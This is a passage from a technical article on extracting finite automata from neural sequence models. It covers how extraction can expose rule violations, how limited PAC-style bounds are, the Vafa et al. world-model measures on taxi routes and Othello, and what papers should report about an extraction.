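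An extracted automaton can also show that a single error may be part of a pattern. One network wrongly accepted the word abcee, and the symbols abce formed a loop in the extracted DFA, which suggested that the network would also accept words with more repetitions of abce before the final e. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested every number of repetitions from 1 to 100, and the network wrongly accepted every word. They found similar loops for 81 of the 109 violations, counting a loop if more than 20 of the 100 repetitions gave a violation. The DFA predicts that the pattern holds for any number of repetitions, but the tests confirm it only up to 100.

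### Learning only the violations

In their on-the-fly method, Mayr and colleagues apply L* to the set of words that the network accepts and the property forbids, without trying to describe the network itself. To answer a membership query, the program runs the network on the word and checks the word against the property. The property doesn't have to be regular, because the program only needs to check individual words against it.

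If the network satisfies the property, the set of words that violate it is empty, and a one-state DFA describes that set however complicated the network is. If L* returns a DFA with an empty language and the DFA passes the random tests, the usual PAC bound applies to the probability of a violation. A nonempty language proves that the network violates the property, because L* would have kept the one-state DFA that rejects everything unless a query had found a real violation. The other words the DFA accepts are only possible violations until someone runs the network on them.

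An empty language is evidence only to the extent that the test words could have exposed a violation. For example, long random words with equally likely symbols would almost never reveal that the fading network violates the property "once a 1 has been seen, always accept".

A bound can also be correct but useless. Khmelnitsky and colleagues also used their method to check whether small changes to a word affect the network's answer. They call a network robust around a word if a random word has a probability of less than ε of being both close to that word and misclassified. But only about two in a billion random binary words of length 50 are within five changes of a given word. With ε = 0.01, as in their experiments, a network would meet this definition even if it misclassified all of these nearby words. A useful bound would limit the probability of misclassification among the nearby words alone.

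Methods that use the network's weights can replace these probabilities with proofs, though so far for narrower properties. Jacoby and colleagues used invariants to prove robustness over a limited number of steps. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, calculate bounds on the network's states. To address the errors that build up as these bounds pass from step to step, they split the range of a unit's possible inputs so that a ReLU becomes exact on each part, but only at the time steps that matter most for the result. On image and pen-stroke data, this verified more cases than bounds without splitting, but it covers only inputs close to a given one.

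Networks that control an agent raise the same problem. Khmelnitsky and colleagues mention a complete and automatic method for recurrent networks that act in an environment, but it only handles properties over a bounded number of steps. Someone who finds a dangerous sequence in an automaton extracted from such a network can replay it on the network, but if they find none, the network may still be dangerous.

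### High agreement with the wrong structure

An automaton may agree with a network on nearly every test and still not have roughly the right states. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give good evidence of this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on sequences from a known DFA and examined whether the transformers had learned its states, but they didn't extract automata.

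In a simple game, players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. A model that always gives all seven columns equal probability contains no information about the board. Yet if each column holds 1,000 disks, the model's next move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

Their measures build on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which implies that for any two distinct states of a minimal DFA, some continuation is accepted from one but not the other. The *compression* measure checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. For two sequences that lead to different states, the *distinction* measures check whether the model allows the right continuations after one but not the other. A model allows a continuation if it gives every symbol a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

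The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. The DFA is the street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, together with the destination of each ride. The transformers read an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, and learned to predict the next direction. Vafa and colleagues trained them on shortest paths, shortest paths with noisy street lengths, or random walks. They then forced detours by sometimes replacing a predicted direction with another legal one.

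| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The model trained on shortest paths also found the true shortest path 97% of the time. But in 90% of the compression tests, it treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, almost a third of its routes failed.

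Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the routes that the random-walk model generated. The map contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to cross above others. For comparison, they reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the model's own. This map was much closer to the real one. So the error rate alone can't distinguish a model that has a nearly correct map and occasionally slips from one that has an incoherent map.

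They found similar problems elsewhere. Two transformers that play the board game Othello looked alike on the older tests, but the one trained on championship games did badly on the new measures and failed immediately when forced to make unexpected moves. GPT-4 solved every logic puzzle about seating three people, but its compression score was only 0.21. The eight language models in this test scored between 0.08 and 0.53. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to current models.

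Scores based on valid outputs remain common. Fishell and colleagues, for example, evaluate learned models by the percentage of generated traces that the original system accepts. A model that always generated the same valid trace would score 100%.

We can use the compression test on extracted automata too. We take two words that lead to the same DFA state, add the same continuation to both and run the network on the results. If the network accepts one and rejects the other, the DFA must be wrong about one of them. For example, the words 1 and 10000000000 both lead to the state "1 seen" in the two-state DFA for the fading network. When we add six more 0s to each, the network accepts the first and rejects the second.

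### Is equivalence necessary?

Those who extract automata to understand or debug networks have a good case that they don't need equivalence. Weiss and colleagues found mistakes in networks with perfect test scores without reaching equivalence, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues found real faults using DFAs with only two states. For this kind of work, an approximate automaton that is available now is more useful than an equivalent one that may not exist.

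For safety, however, rare inputs are often the ones that matter. If a system classifies a million sequences a day, an error rate of 0.05% allows 500 errors a day. The rate may also be irrelevant if an attacker chooses the inputs, or if the inputs change after testing, as they did for the taxi models when detours began. We need a proof in these cases, but a one-sided proof of the relevant property is usually enough.

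An approximate automaton is also harder to justify for explanation than for debugging. We can check a suspected bug by running the network, but there is no such simple test for an explanation. For example, the explanation "the network remembers whether it has seen a 1" predicts the fading network's answers almost perfectly on random words, but it is wrong about how the network works.

### What to report

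Readers can only judge an extracted automaton if they know how the extraction ended and what happened afterwards. A paper that presents one should therefore state:

- whether the extraction converged or reached a time or size limit, and which safeguards against early stopping it used;
- how many words the authors tested after extraction, how they generated them, and how often the automaton and the network disagreed in each direction;
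- the length of the longest word on which they ran the network;
- whether they compared the automaton with the network or with the target language;
- any assumption behind a stronger claim, such as a maximum number of states, a bound on noise or exact arithmetic.

An honest report on the fading network might look like this. The extraction converged on a two-state DFA after running the network on five words of at most two symbols. The DFA and the network then agreed on 369 random words of 100 symbols, with 0 and 1 equally likely, which supports an error rate below 1% on such words at 95% confidence. Hardly any of these words had long runs of 0s. The DFA is equivalent to the network if two states are enough to describe the network, which nobody has shown.
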